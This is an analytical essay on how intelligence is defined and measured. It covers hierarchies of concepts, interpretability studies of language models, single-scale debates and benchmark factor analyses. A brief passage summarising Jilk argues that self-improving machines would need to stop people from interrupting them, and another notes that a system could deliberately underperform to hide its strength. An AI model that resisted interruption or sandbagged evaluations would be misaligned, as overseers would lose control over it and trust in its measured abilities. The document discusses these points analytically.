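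Connecting and using concepts matters as much as forming them. A student who can recite the definition of acceleration but can't tell whether a bus is accelerating has not connected the concept to experience, and one who can tell but never draws any conclusion from that is not using the concept. This version of the definition combines ideas from several authors, some of whom would not accept it as a definition of intelligence.

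### Three kinds of hierarchy

Writers on intelligence use the word "hierarchy" in several senses. Psychologists use it for an ordering of abilities with *g* at the top. Others use it to rank whole machines by what they can do. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) has seven levels, from thermostats and other simple automation at level 0, through programs that follow rules or learn from examples, to conscious and compassionate machines at level 6. A machine belongs on a higher level if it can learn functions that machines on lower levels can't. A machine on level 3 doesn't have to contain anything from level 2. The article concluded that no machine existing at the time had any intelligence.

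*Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) ranks kinds of intelligence rather than machines. Immediate intelligence means choosing the best action here and now. Cumulative intelligence adds learning over a lifetime, and full-spectrum intelligence adds many other human capacities, such as language, self-awareness, feelings and collaboration. Each level includes the one below it, but an agent could in principle have all these capacities with only fairly simple concepts.

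In a hierarchy of concepts, each higher concept consists of lower ones. Rosenbloom builds up to his definition of intelligence this way, although the resulting definition is not itself a hierarchy of concepts. He defines a system as an object with mechanisms, a being as a system that can sense and act, and so on up to intelligence.

### What the levels make possible

Suppose level 0 consists of primitives, which have no parts, and each concept above it combines five concepts from the level below. A first-level concept then contains 5 primitives, a second-level concept 25, a third-level concept 125 and a fourth-level concept 625.

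A mind that can hold only five items at once can't think about 625 primitives directly, but it can reach any one of them in four steps. It thinks about the five parts of the fourth-level concept, chooses one, looks at the five parts of that, and continues down to the primitives. Without the third level, it would face 25 second-level concepts at once and could go no further.

Mathematicians depend heavily on such levels. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, studied MathLib, a library of roughly 500,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They measured three properties of the entries:

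- An entry's depth is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to primitives.
- Its wrapped length is the number of words and symbols in its own text.
- Its unwrapped length is the number of primitives it would contain if someone replaced every name with its definition, and kept going until only primitives remained.

Entries were about equally long at every depth, with a median mostly between 50 and 120 words and symbols up to a depth of about 300. But unwrapped length roughly doubled with each level. One theorem with a wrapped length of 9 would contain about 2 × 10⁵⁴ primitives when unwrapped, and the largest entry, a result in algebraic geometry, would contain about 10¹⁰⁴. These figures count every appearance of a primitive, so nobody has to learn that many separate facts. But nobody could read or even write down such a theorem without the intermediate levels.

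A hierarchy of concepts is useful only where the subject has repeated structure for the concepts to capture. With names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, we can express any number up to 999,999 as a sum of at most 54 pieces, nine of each size including ones. Tally marks would take up to 999,999. Names help much less with arbitrary strings of letters, because the order of the letters matters and there are so many possible strings. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names grows only as a fixed power of the strings' length, the names can't shorten every string by more than a constant factor. They conclude that the mathematics humans value is a tiny, unusually compressible part of all possible formal deductions.

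### From sensation to abstraction

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the most detailed account of how a mind might build such a hierarchy. The chapter, written for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, then titled *Real AI*, divides a mind into five levels. The lowest is code, which corresponds to neurons in humans, and the second is sensory modalities, such as sight and hearing. The third is concepts, which the mind abstracts from experience and stores for reuse. The fourth is thoughts, which combine concepts for a single occasion, as a sentence does. The fifth is deliberation, which consists of sequences of thoughts that explain, predict or plan.

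These five levels describe the design of a mind and don't measure its intelligence. A child and a physicist both have all five. The physicist's concepts build on more layers of other concepts, but that difference lies within the concept level.

Some concepts lie close to the senses. To learn "red" from a set of examples, a system with color vision only has to notice that their colors are similar. "Five" is harder for a system that can't perceive number directly. Yudkowsky suggests that it could get there in steps:

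1. It learns that objects don't appear or disappear for no reason.
2. By putting pegs in holes, it learns that one peg can't fill two holes and that two pegs won't fit in one.
3. It learns to notice when a peg or a hole is left over.
4. It combines these ideas into one-to-one mapping, in which every item in one group has its own partner in the other and nothing is left over.
5. It remembers one group of five objects and calls any other group "five" if it maps one-to-one onto the remembered group.

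A programmer could build in a counter for billiard balls, which would be much faster, but it wouldn't work for groups of balls, sounds, or the system's own thoughts unless the programmer had thought of each case. The system also couldn't take the counter apart to make new concepts, as it can with the concept "five" by changing one part. Allowing leftover items in the group it is testing gives it "five or more", and comparing two new groups with each other gives it "the same number as".

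*A Model for General Intelligence* (Yaworsky, 2018) describes a simpler hierarchy, with physical signals at the bottom, information in the middle and abstractions at the top. As signals move up, many combine into few. They lose their physical form and their connection to a particular moment, until only their essence remains as ideas, principles and theories. *Realizing Intelligence* (Yaworsky, 2018) comes closest to defining intelligence by height in the hierarchy, since it claims that intelligence capabilities increase at higher levels.

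This account doesn't explain what makes an abstraction a good one. Adding up the brightness of every pixel in a photograph also turns millions of signals into one, and the total contains no information about form, but nobody would call it a concept. Yudkowsky's example shows that discarding information isn't always enough to form a concept. Discarding everything except color gets a system most of the way to "red" because color is already part of the image, but no amount of discarding will produce "five" if the senses don't report number. Yaworsky also says that higher entities are more significant "by definition", which assumes what a theory of this kind most needs to show.

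Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Concepts is All You Need*, describe a similar hierarchy, from features the senses detect, to an individual dog called Rover, to "dog", to "animal". They think an AGI must keep forming such concepts, so its ability to acquire knowledge matters more than the knowledge it starts with. It wouldn't necessarily need sharp senses or a capable body, since Helen Keller did outstanding intellectual work without sight or hearing, and Stephen Hawking did so with very little movement.

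Voss's company had spent about 20 years developing a system called AIGO along these lines. In August 2023, Voss and Jovanović gave 419 simple statements to AIGO and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and then asked them 737 questions. One statement was that Tina wanted a dog and a cat, and another was that she actually only wanted a cat. AIGO answered 88.89% of the questions correctly, Claude 2 answered 35.33%, and GPT-4 answered less than 1%. The test was mostly about remembering and updating facts, so it is weak evidence about which system had the higher concepts, and both language models are long out of date.

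### Concepts and the intelligence explosion

Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, argues that concepts are necessary for an intelligence explosion, the process Good described in which machines design ever better machines. Jilk uses the term "conceptual-linguistic faculty" for the ability to organize experience into concepts and access them through language. A concept in this sense links a word to what the mind has learned about its meaning from perceiving and acting. Seeing a bank might bring to mind the word "bank", then "mortgage", then the smell of an old marble lobby. The word can also call up the image, and the strength of the links varies with the context.

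The argument has two parts. First, the machines must be able to design their successors without human help, because otherwise people could stop the process by refusing to help. Designing better hardware requires a deep knowledge of physics and manufacturing. Humans have recorded this knowledge in words, diagrams and tools, which make sense only to someone with the relevant concepts. To use what physicists have written about the speed of light, a machine would have to know what light is, recognize the instruments that measure it, and tell a physics text from a poem. Otherwise it would have to rediscover much of human knowledge, which took humans about 100,000 years to acquire. A machine would be faster, but Jilk thinks it would still take too long to count as an explosion.

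Second, the machines must be able to prevent people from interrupting them. They would have to predict human plans, which depend on human concepts. If their understanding of people were too crude, people would find ways to exploit it.

Jilk doesn't claim that every superintelligence would need this faculty, since humans might build one directly. So the argument gives a reason to care about concepts without defining intelligence in terms of them. In 2017, Jilk thought that no AI had the faculty and that words were of little use to a machine without rich connections to perception. Since then, language models trained mainly on text have learned to use a great deal of human knowledge. Either they have acquired something like Jilk's faculty in an unexpected way, or using human knowledge requires less than Jilk supposed.

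### Concepts without height

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, also defines intelligence by concepts but makes no use of height. A system is intelligent with respect to a concept if, given some examples of it, the system can produce more. For instance, it might see drawings in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli and make new ones. Judges, who may be people or programs, then try to tell the new drawings from the originals. Ng measures the gap between them as

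$$\Delta = \sup_{f \in F}\left|\,\sigma\big(\{f(x) : x \in S\}\big) - \sigma\big(\{f(x') : x' \in \hat{S}\}\big)\right|$$

Here *S* is the set of examples, *Ŝ* is what the system produced, and *F* is the set of judges. Each judge *f* gives every item a score from 0 to 1, and σ summarizes the scores, for instance by averaging them. "Sup" means the largest difference found by any judge. The system passes if Δ is no greater than a tolerance ε.

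For example, suppose the tolerance is 0.1. One judge gives the originals an average of 0.9 for style and the new drawings 0.85, a difference of 0.05. A second judge gives them 0.9 and 0.6, a difference of 0.3. The system fails because one judge can easily tell the new drawings from the originals.

This definition covers a wide range of cases. Ng treats success in Legg and Hutter's sense as a special case, in which the concept is behavior that earns the most reward in a given environment. A program that can no longer learn can still meet the definition, because Ng considers Chollet's efficiency a separate quality. Pigeons can also meet it, and Ng cites an experiment in which they learned within 15 to 30 days to classify images of breast tissue as cancerous or not with up to 95% accuracy.

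But the formula doesn't require the items a system produces to differ from the examples, so a system that returned exact copies would have a Δ of 0 with any set of judges. Ng accepts that a system relying heavily on memory can be intelligent, but the definition would also count a device that only copies, such as a photocopier. The definition also treats all concepts alike, so imitating a drawing style counts as much as producing new theorems in algebraic geometry. Ng describes training a system on many concepts so that it can handle ones it has never seen, which would be a step toward including height.

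### Hierarchies in neural networks

Deep learning takes its name from neural networks with many layers, each working on the output of the layer before. In networks trained on photographs in the 2010s, early layers tended to respond to edges, later ones to textures and parts, and the last to whole objects. This looked like a hierarchy of concepts that nobody had programmed. Jilk found the layered structure similar to human perception in several ways, but noted that the labels the networks produced didn't interact with one another as words do in a human mind.

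We can't tell how high a network's hierarchy of concepts goes by counting its layers, because a network can use several layers to refine a single concept, and a language model can write down an intermediate result and build on it later. Behavior isn't a reliable guide either, since developers can design a system to pass a particular test. Jilk therefore recommended examining the mechanism as well. Interpretability researchers now do this by studying the numbers inside a model as it runs.

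A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Voss and Jovanović object that these vectors reflect which words occur together in text rather than the features of real things, that they are all the same length however simple or complex the concept, and that they don't change after training.

The vectors can form a hierarchy even though the first complaint is true. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) compares vectors with WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, as "dog" to "animal". In vectors based only on which words appear near each other, the main directions of variation separate broad categories first and then finer ones. The same pattern appears in large language models. This makes sense because people write about sparrows and robins in more similar contexts than sparrows and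 lizards.

Researchers disagree about the exact geometry. Park and colleagues linked hierarchy to directions at right angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds on their work and proposes that models arrange concepts in a lattice, a structure in which any two concepts have a closest shared generalization and a closest shared special case. This structure would support logical operations. The study of word co-occurrence found that a hierarchy can appear without exact right angles.

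This kind of geometry doesn't show that a model has connected its concepts to experience. Yudkowsky pointed out that if someone randomly renamed all the symbols in an old-fashioned knowledge network, nobody could tell whether "G0025" had meant hamburger or chair. If someone consistently replaced every word in a body of text with a code, the codes would occur together in the same patterns as the words did, so the vectors would form the same hierarchy.

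It also doesn't show that the model uses the hierarchy. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four fairly small open models. The researchers used hierarchies of places, people, organizations, living things and research topics, and kept only relations that the models already knew. From examples such as Tokyo and Japan, they calculated how to convert a model's representation of a thing into its representation of the category or whole above it, which gave them a direction inside the model for each higher concept. For places, they developed the method on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

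Using the directions, Sakata and colleagues identified the right higher concept 75% of the time on average in Llama 3.1 8B. When they shuffled the correct answers, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models. They then tried to change a model's predictions. For the phrase "Paris is part of", for example, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now gave Germany a higher probability than France. Such changes worked 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, while random changes of the same size almost never did. Changing the concept directly above a thing sometimes also changed the model's predictions about still higher concepts in a consistent way.

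In Qwen3 14B, Sakata and colleagues could identify the right group for a living thing 80% of the time but could change the model's prediction only 12% of the time. A model can therefore contain information in a form that researchers can read but the model itself uses little. Some of the errors were odd. For example, the directions in Llama 3.1 8B correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but then placed them among the fish.

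Together, these studies give good evidence that language models organize what they know into levels of generality, and some evidence that they use this organization. But the hierarchies in these experiments have only a few levels, and they consist of kinds and parts. A dog is a kind of animal, but nobody forms the concept "animal" by combining "dog" with other concepts, the way Yudkowsky's system forms "five" from one-to-one mapping. We don't yet know how many levels of that sort of concept language models can build. A speaker in the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, so we should be careful about inferring this ability from a few successes.

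### Problems with measuring height

The height of a hierarchy has no agreed unit. In Rosenbloom's definitions, the longest chain from "object" to "immediate intelligence" has eleven steps. Three of them, "brain", "mind" and "cognitive being", lead up to "agent". If Rosenbloom had defined an agent as a being with goals, he would have reached much the same concept in eight steps. Depth in MathLib likewise depends partly on how its contributors arranged their definitions. In their mathematical models, Aksenov and colleagues avoid this dependence by counting levels in the most efficient expression of each item, but no program can find that expression for every possible system.

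A worse problem is that a more capable mind may need fewer levels. A mind that can hold 50 items at once can cover 6.25 million primitives in four levels (50⁴). A mind that can hold only five needs ten levels to cover as many. If we judged intelligence by height alone, we would have to call the second mind more intelligent.

A defender of the definition could propose measuring each concept by the number of levels a standard mind would need to reach it. Someone would have to choose the standard mind, much as someone has to choose the reference machine for universal intelligence, but the choice would matter less here. In this example, switching from a five-item standard to a 50-item one would divide every height by about 2.4 and leave the order unchanged.

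A hierarchy of concepts can also have many levels and be useless. Astrologers start from the positions of the planets, sort them into signs and houses, combine these into birth charts, and use the charts to make predictions. Their concepts form several levels, start from observation and are widely used, but don't help anyone predict people's futures. The natural reply is that only concepts that help a mind predict or control something should count. Yudkowsky similarly says that effective intelligence comes "not by having concepts but by using concepts".

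This reply works, but it makes success the test of a good hierarchy, so one might as well measure success directly. Legg and Hutter could say that concepts, like learning and understanding, are only a means of achieving goals. Ng's pigeons classified images of cancer very well, presumably without any concept of cancer, and a machine might solve much harder problems without the relevant concepts.

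One answer is that scientists often define a thing by its underlying structure. They define water as H₂O even though people first knew it as the clear liquid in rivers. If every mind with broad abilities turned out to have a tall hierarchy of concepts, we might reasonably say that intelligence consists in building one. But so far we know of only one species that builds very tall hierarchies, and machines may achieve similar breadth in another way. Another answer is that a lack of concepts would explain why people hesitate to call Block's lookup-table machine intelligent. In practice, though, any table we could build would run out of entries and the machine would start to fail, so a measure of success would detect the difference too.

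People also get concepts from their culture. An ordinary ten-year-old today uses zero and place notation, which Archimedes did not have, but nobody thinks the child is more intelligent. The definition must therefore be based on the concepts a mind could form given the same teaching and time as others, rather than the concepts it already has. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning, except that learning concepts that build on many others counts for more.

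The hierarchy of concepts is more convincing as an explanation of how a limited mind can understand complicated things than as a definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky would probably agree, since he blames many of AI's early failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence. The explanation still matters for predicting what machines will be able to do, because a system that can build new concepts on old ones has a means of going beyond its training tasks.

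### Climbing faster or climbing higher

On this definition, a machine could surpass humans by climbing the same hierarchy of concepts faster. Yudkowsky notes that human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips can carry out billions of consecutive steps a second. A machine might therefore work through a century of mathematics in a few weeks. Each new concept would still build on others that people could learn, so a patient person could eventually understand them all.

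The more radical possibility is that a machine could form concepts that no human can. The example with 625 primitives suggests that a hierarchy's height alone wouldn't put its concepts beyond humans, because a mind that holds five items at once can learn a hierarchy of any height if no concept in it has more than five parts. But such a mind couldn't grasp a concept with, say, 50 parts that all depended on one another and couldn't be sorted into smaller groups, because it would have no intermediate levels to use. A mind that could hold 50 items would grasp the concept in a single step.

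A machine could also start from different perceptions. Yudkowsky suggests giving an AI a sense for computer code that works as directly as human sight. Programmers can only reason about code step by step, so they might have only an indirect understanding of concepts that began with such a sense, like the understanding that people blind from birth have of color.

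## Whether intelligence has a single scale

A machine with senses unlike ours might understand things we can't and still miss things that are obvious to us. It would then be hard to say which of us was more intelligent, or whether the question even has an answer. Many people who discuss AI assume it does, and treat intelligence like height, with mice near the bottom, people higher up, and machines growing until they match and then surpass us.

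Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call the idea that intelligence has a single scale the linear model. They note that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" sometimes rely on it, since intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale for it to grow on. Good's original argument doesn't need such a scale, but anyone who says that machines have surpassed humans in intelligence overall, not just in one ability, needs some way to compare whole minds.

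### The case against one scale

In a passage quoted by The New Atlantis, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made an earlier version of this case by asking readers to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. He argued that if intelligence had one dimension, we should be able to put them in order, and that we have no evidence of such an order. The New Atlantis adds that dogs respond to people's voices, faces and gestures in ways that chimpanzees can't, but can't use tools as crows do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. That goes too far, because the list shows only that we can't rank some pairs of minds, and we may be able to rank others.

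The psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but they are poor at long-term planning because their minds are changing so fast.

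Such trade-offs can coexist with the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A household that spends more on rent has less left for holidays, but across a city, the households with the highest rents may also take the most holidays, because some have much more money than others. Minds could work in the same way, with trade-offs inside each one and large differences in overall resources between them. Gopnik's trade-offs therefore rule out neither a general factor in people nor a machine that beats us at everything, since such a machine could have far more resources to divide.

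The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the most thorough case against a single scale. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they deny that there is any natural way to list or weight the goals and environments. Someone could sort all cognitive work into types, weight each type, and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but a different and about equally plausible list could give a very different number.

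The lists of abilities people use also favor humans. We can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that blaming a language model for failing in a desert with no electricity would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for being helpless in the ocean. Even among the things humans do well, it is unclear which belong together. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes complex processing but has little obvious connection to solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence excludes a large part of human thought, but including it means deciding how much it counts.

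They call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can make a program mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and others found that such programs respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see, which counts against critics who took these errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody considers that evidence against human intelligence. So a machine can make an absurd mistake and still be intelligent, or score high on an IQ test without being broadly capable.

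Their case is weakest on correlations. They cite Howard Gardner to claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans, which is hard to reconcile with average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests. They also say that reducing intelligence to one number loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. So the case against a single scale for machines depends partly on whether machines' abilities rise and fall together, which researchers can check.

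### Comparing minds with and without weights

Suppose a machine scores 99, 99 and 30 on three tasks, and a human scores 60 on each. Which of them ranks higher depends on how much we let strengths make up for weaknesses.

| Way of combining the scores | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 76 | 60 |
| Geometric mean, which penalizes low scores somewhat | 66.5 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean, which penalizes them more | 56 | 60 |
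| Worst task only | 30 | 60 |

The ranking also depends on how we count tasks. If the third task is housework, someone could split it into cooking, cleaning and laundry. If the machine scores 30 on each, its ordinary average falls to 57.6 and the human wins, although the machine has not changed.

We could avoid these choices by asking whether either one dominates the other, meaning it does at least as well on every task and better on some. Here, neither does. A single task on which the human does better prevents the machine from dominating, and a longer list makes such a task more likely. If a machine had an independent 95% chance of beating a person on each of 100 tasks, it would have only about a 0.6% chance of beating them on all 100. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another over the full set of computable environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some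 advantages for as long as human minds and AI work differently, so a machine might be ahead at almost everything and never dominate us. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows for this.

It is often most informative to state which weights would change the result. In the example, the machine has the higher weighted average unless the third task counts for more than about 57% of the total weight. People with quite different values can accept that statement, and they learn more from it than from "76 to 60" or "neither dominates".

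There are also ways to compare minds without choosing any tasks. Dan Mitropolsky, of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, proposes a generalization of the Turing test, in which people try to tell whether they are talking to a machine. In the version described in *What is Intelligence? Or “Distinguishability is All You Need”* (Mitropolsky, 2026), any agent can be the examiner. To compare *A* with *B*, a copy of *B* has a conversation with an unknown partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of *B*, and half the time it is *A* pretending to be *B*. The examiner then guesses which. *A* ranks at least as high as *B* if the examiner does hardly better than chance:

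$$A \geq_\epsilon B \quad\text{if}\quad \Pr(B \text{ guesses correctly}) \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Here ε is a small margin. *A* ranks strictly higher if *B* also fails to pass as *A*.

The idea is that a capable system can pretend to be worse than it is but not better. In the three-task example, the machine could hide its strength on the first two tasks by making deliberate mistakes, but a human examiner could catch it on the third. The human would fail to pass as the machine on the first two. Because each fails to imitate the other, neither would rank higher, just as neither dominates. The definition therefore allows agents that can't be compared, although Mitropolsky writes that any two agents can be.

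A proper ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if *A* ranks at least as high as *B*, and *B* at least as high as *C*, then *A* ranks at least as high as *C*. Mitropolsky has proved this only for a modified test in which the examiner can consult a fresh copy of itself. The proof also requires that the agents sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third agent, and that their own imitations do not depend on what came earlier in the conversation.

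The proof goes roughly as follows. When *B* asks its partner to imitate *C*, *A*'s imitation has to look just like *B*'s own, or *B* would know it was talking to *A*. If *C* could tell the two imitations apart, *B* could catch *A* by asking a copy of itself to judge them as *C* would. So *A*'s imitation of *C* must be as good as *B*'s, which is good enough to fool *C*.

One problem is that imitation can require inside knowledge as well as ability. A trivial chatbot could recognize its own copies by asking for a secret password. No other system, however capable, could pass as this chatbot, so nothing would rank above it. Mitropolsky suggests letting the imitator first question a copy of the agent it has to imitate, which would help. Conversely, a brilliant system that always guessed at random as examiner would rank no higher than a thermostat. In March 2026, Mitropolsky was testing leading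 models against one another to see whether the method ranks them sensibly.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that researchers should stop aiming for generality. They say humans only seem general because we judge generality by what humans do. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen only seems good compared with other humans.

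In place of AGI, they propose superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's view, but they object to calling such a system general and to using humans as the benchmark.

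The definition doesn't require a system to be good at everything at once. Suppose the machine in the example retrained for the third task and its scores changed from 99, 99 and 30 to 50, 50 and 70. It could then beat the human at any one of the tasks by retraining for it, although neither version beats the human at all three. Since the system has to be able to beat humans at every human task, those tasks don't need weights. But Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks outside the human range count as useful. Speed of learning also has no single scale, because one system might learn languages faster while another learns sports faster.

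They also argue that specialized systems will beat general ones. A system that divides limited energy among infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, and learning one task can interfere with another. Their best example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes extremely well because its developers designed it for that. They doubt that a system that also folded laundry could match it.

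This is plausible when the specialist and the generalist have equal resources and the tasks have little in common. But many tasks have a lot in common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that early large language models, trained to predict ordinary web text, overtook specialized programs at many language tasks. A generalist also doesn't have to beat every specialist machine to beat every human.

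In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to LeCun's claim that humans aren't general. As Goldfeder and colleagues report, Hassabis wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", which means success in all computable environments. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" because, like a Turing machine (an idealized general-purpose computer), they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

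LeCun and his co-authors reply that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They aren't sure that a brain is equivalent to a Turing machine, but even if it is, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that the fraction is tiny. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no for every possible set of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, written out in full, is a table with more than 10³⁰ entries. Most of these rules have no pattern that would make them shorter, so no person or machine could learn them, and nobody would want a machine to.

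If we count only problems with patterns that someone might care about, people can learn an enormous range of them, so Hassabis is also right in a reasonable sense. But we can't use his kind of generality to judge whether machines have surpassed us, because an old laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, which would make it as general as a person.

### One factor across many models

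*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme hypotheses about what AI benchmarks measure. The first, which it calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, is that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. The second is that one general ability accounts for everything the benchmarks share. Researchers can compare these hypotheses by analyzing how models' scores on different tests vary together, as psychologists do with people's scores.

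The first studies used models that are now long out of date. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to 29 models and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word). Larger models tended to do better on all three. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modeling (−0.50), which a single ability cannot easily explain. The sample was small, and the statistical model fitted the data poorly.

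Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. All 12 tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average. They had expected four clusters of abilities like those psychologists find in people, but a model with those four clusters failed. They settled on a model with a strong general factor and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

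The correlations were higher than in humans partly because the tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, so luck had less effect on the scores. The tests were also less varied than a good IQ test, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor represents intelligence or only achievement.

These two studies conflict less than they seem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that both found largely positive correlations between tests. Burnell and colleagues' three factors also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so researchers could put a general factor above them, as psychologists do with broad abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to develop batteries that cover most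 of human intelligence, and AI may need a different range of tests.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal component analysis, a simple kind of factor analysis that finds the weighted totals of the scores that capture the most variation. The first component was close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together they accounted for about 97% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues used components like these, with data only from weaker models, to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. This counts in favor of such summaries by Carnap's test of fruitfulness, though programming ability in particular drove the prediction.

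Two 2026 studies also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) interprets it as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined how the factor has changed over time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so Krakauer subtracted the score predicted from each model's release date. A single component then accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%.

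| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component: nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component: 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

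The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because principal components slightly overstate how much the tests share.

Krakauer thinks the general factor weakened as companies began to specialize their models. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. With so few models, this decline could easily be due to chance.

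Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores. The remainders on different tests were mostly negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average, which Krakauer reads as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. There may be real trade-offs between particular abilities, but this average isn't evidence of them, because arithmetic alone produces almost the same figure. When five tests count about equally toward the general component, the remainders have to add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one test must come with low ones on others, and the average correlation must be about −0.25.

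### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI gives each model a single score on its Capabilities Index, which it calculates from 41 benchmarks using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method resembles one developed for comparing students who took different exams. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, and a model rates higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. It can also compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both.

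The index works because models finish in a similar order on most benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in other categories almost as well as in the same category. Epoch AI warns that the correlations are higher when the models were released years apart, because such models differ on almost any task.

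In a separate analysis, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, Epoch AI found that the first principal component accounted for about half the variation. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component probably reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on agents that write code.

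### What a common factor can and can't show

A general factor across models doesn't prove that any one model has a general capacity. Suppose three companies train models on 10, 20 and 30 units of mathematical text, each with an equal amount of legal text, and each kind of text improves scores only in its own subject. Scores in the two subjects would correlate perfectly and one factor would explain all the variation in them, even though nothing a model learned in one subject helped it in the other.

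Something like this could be happening with real models. Ruan and colleagues found that within each model family, the first component rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and model size. Krakauer adds that companies train on much of the same internet text and try to do well on the same known benchmarks. Correcting for release dates removes only part of the problem, because companies also release large and small models at the same time.

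Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and all the abilities improve because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which is slight evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be an unusual task that no developer had trained for, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model without knowing everything in its training data.

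The answer matters for predicting AI progress. In a deep world, AI should keep improving at tasks nobody has worked on, but in a contingent world someone has to pay for every improvement, though rich companies might do so for a long time.

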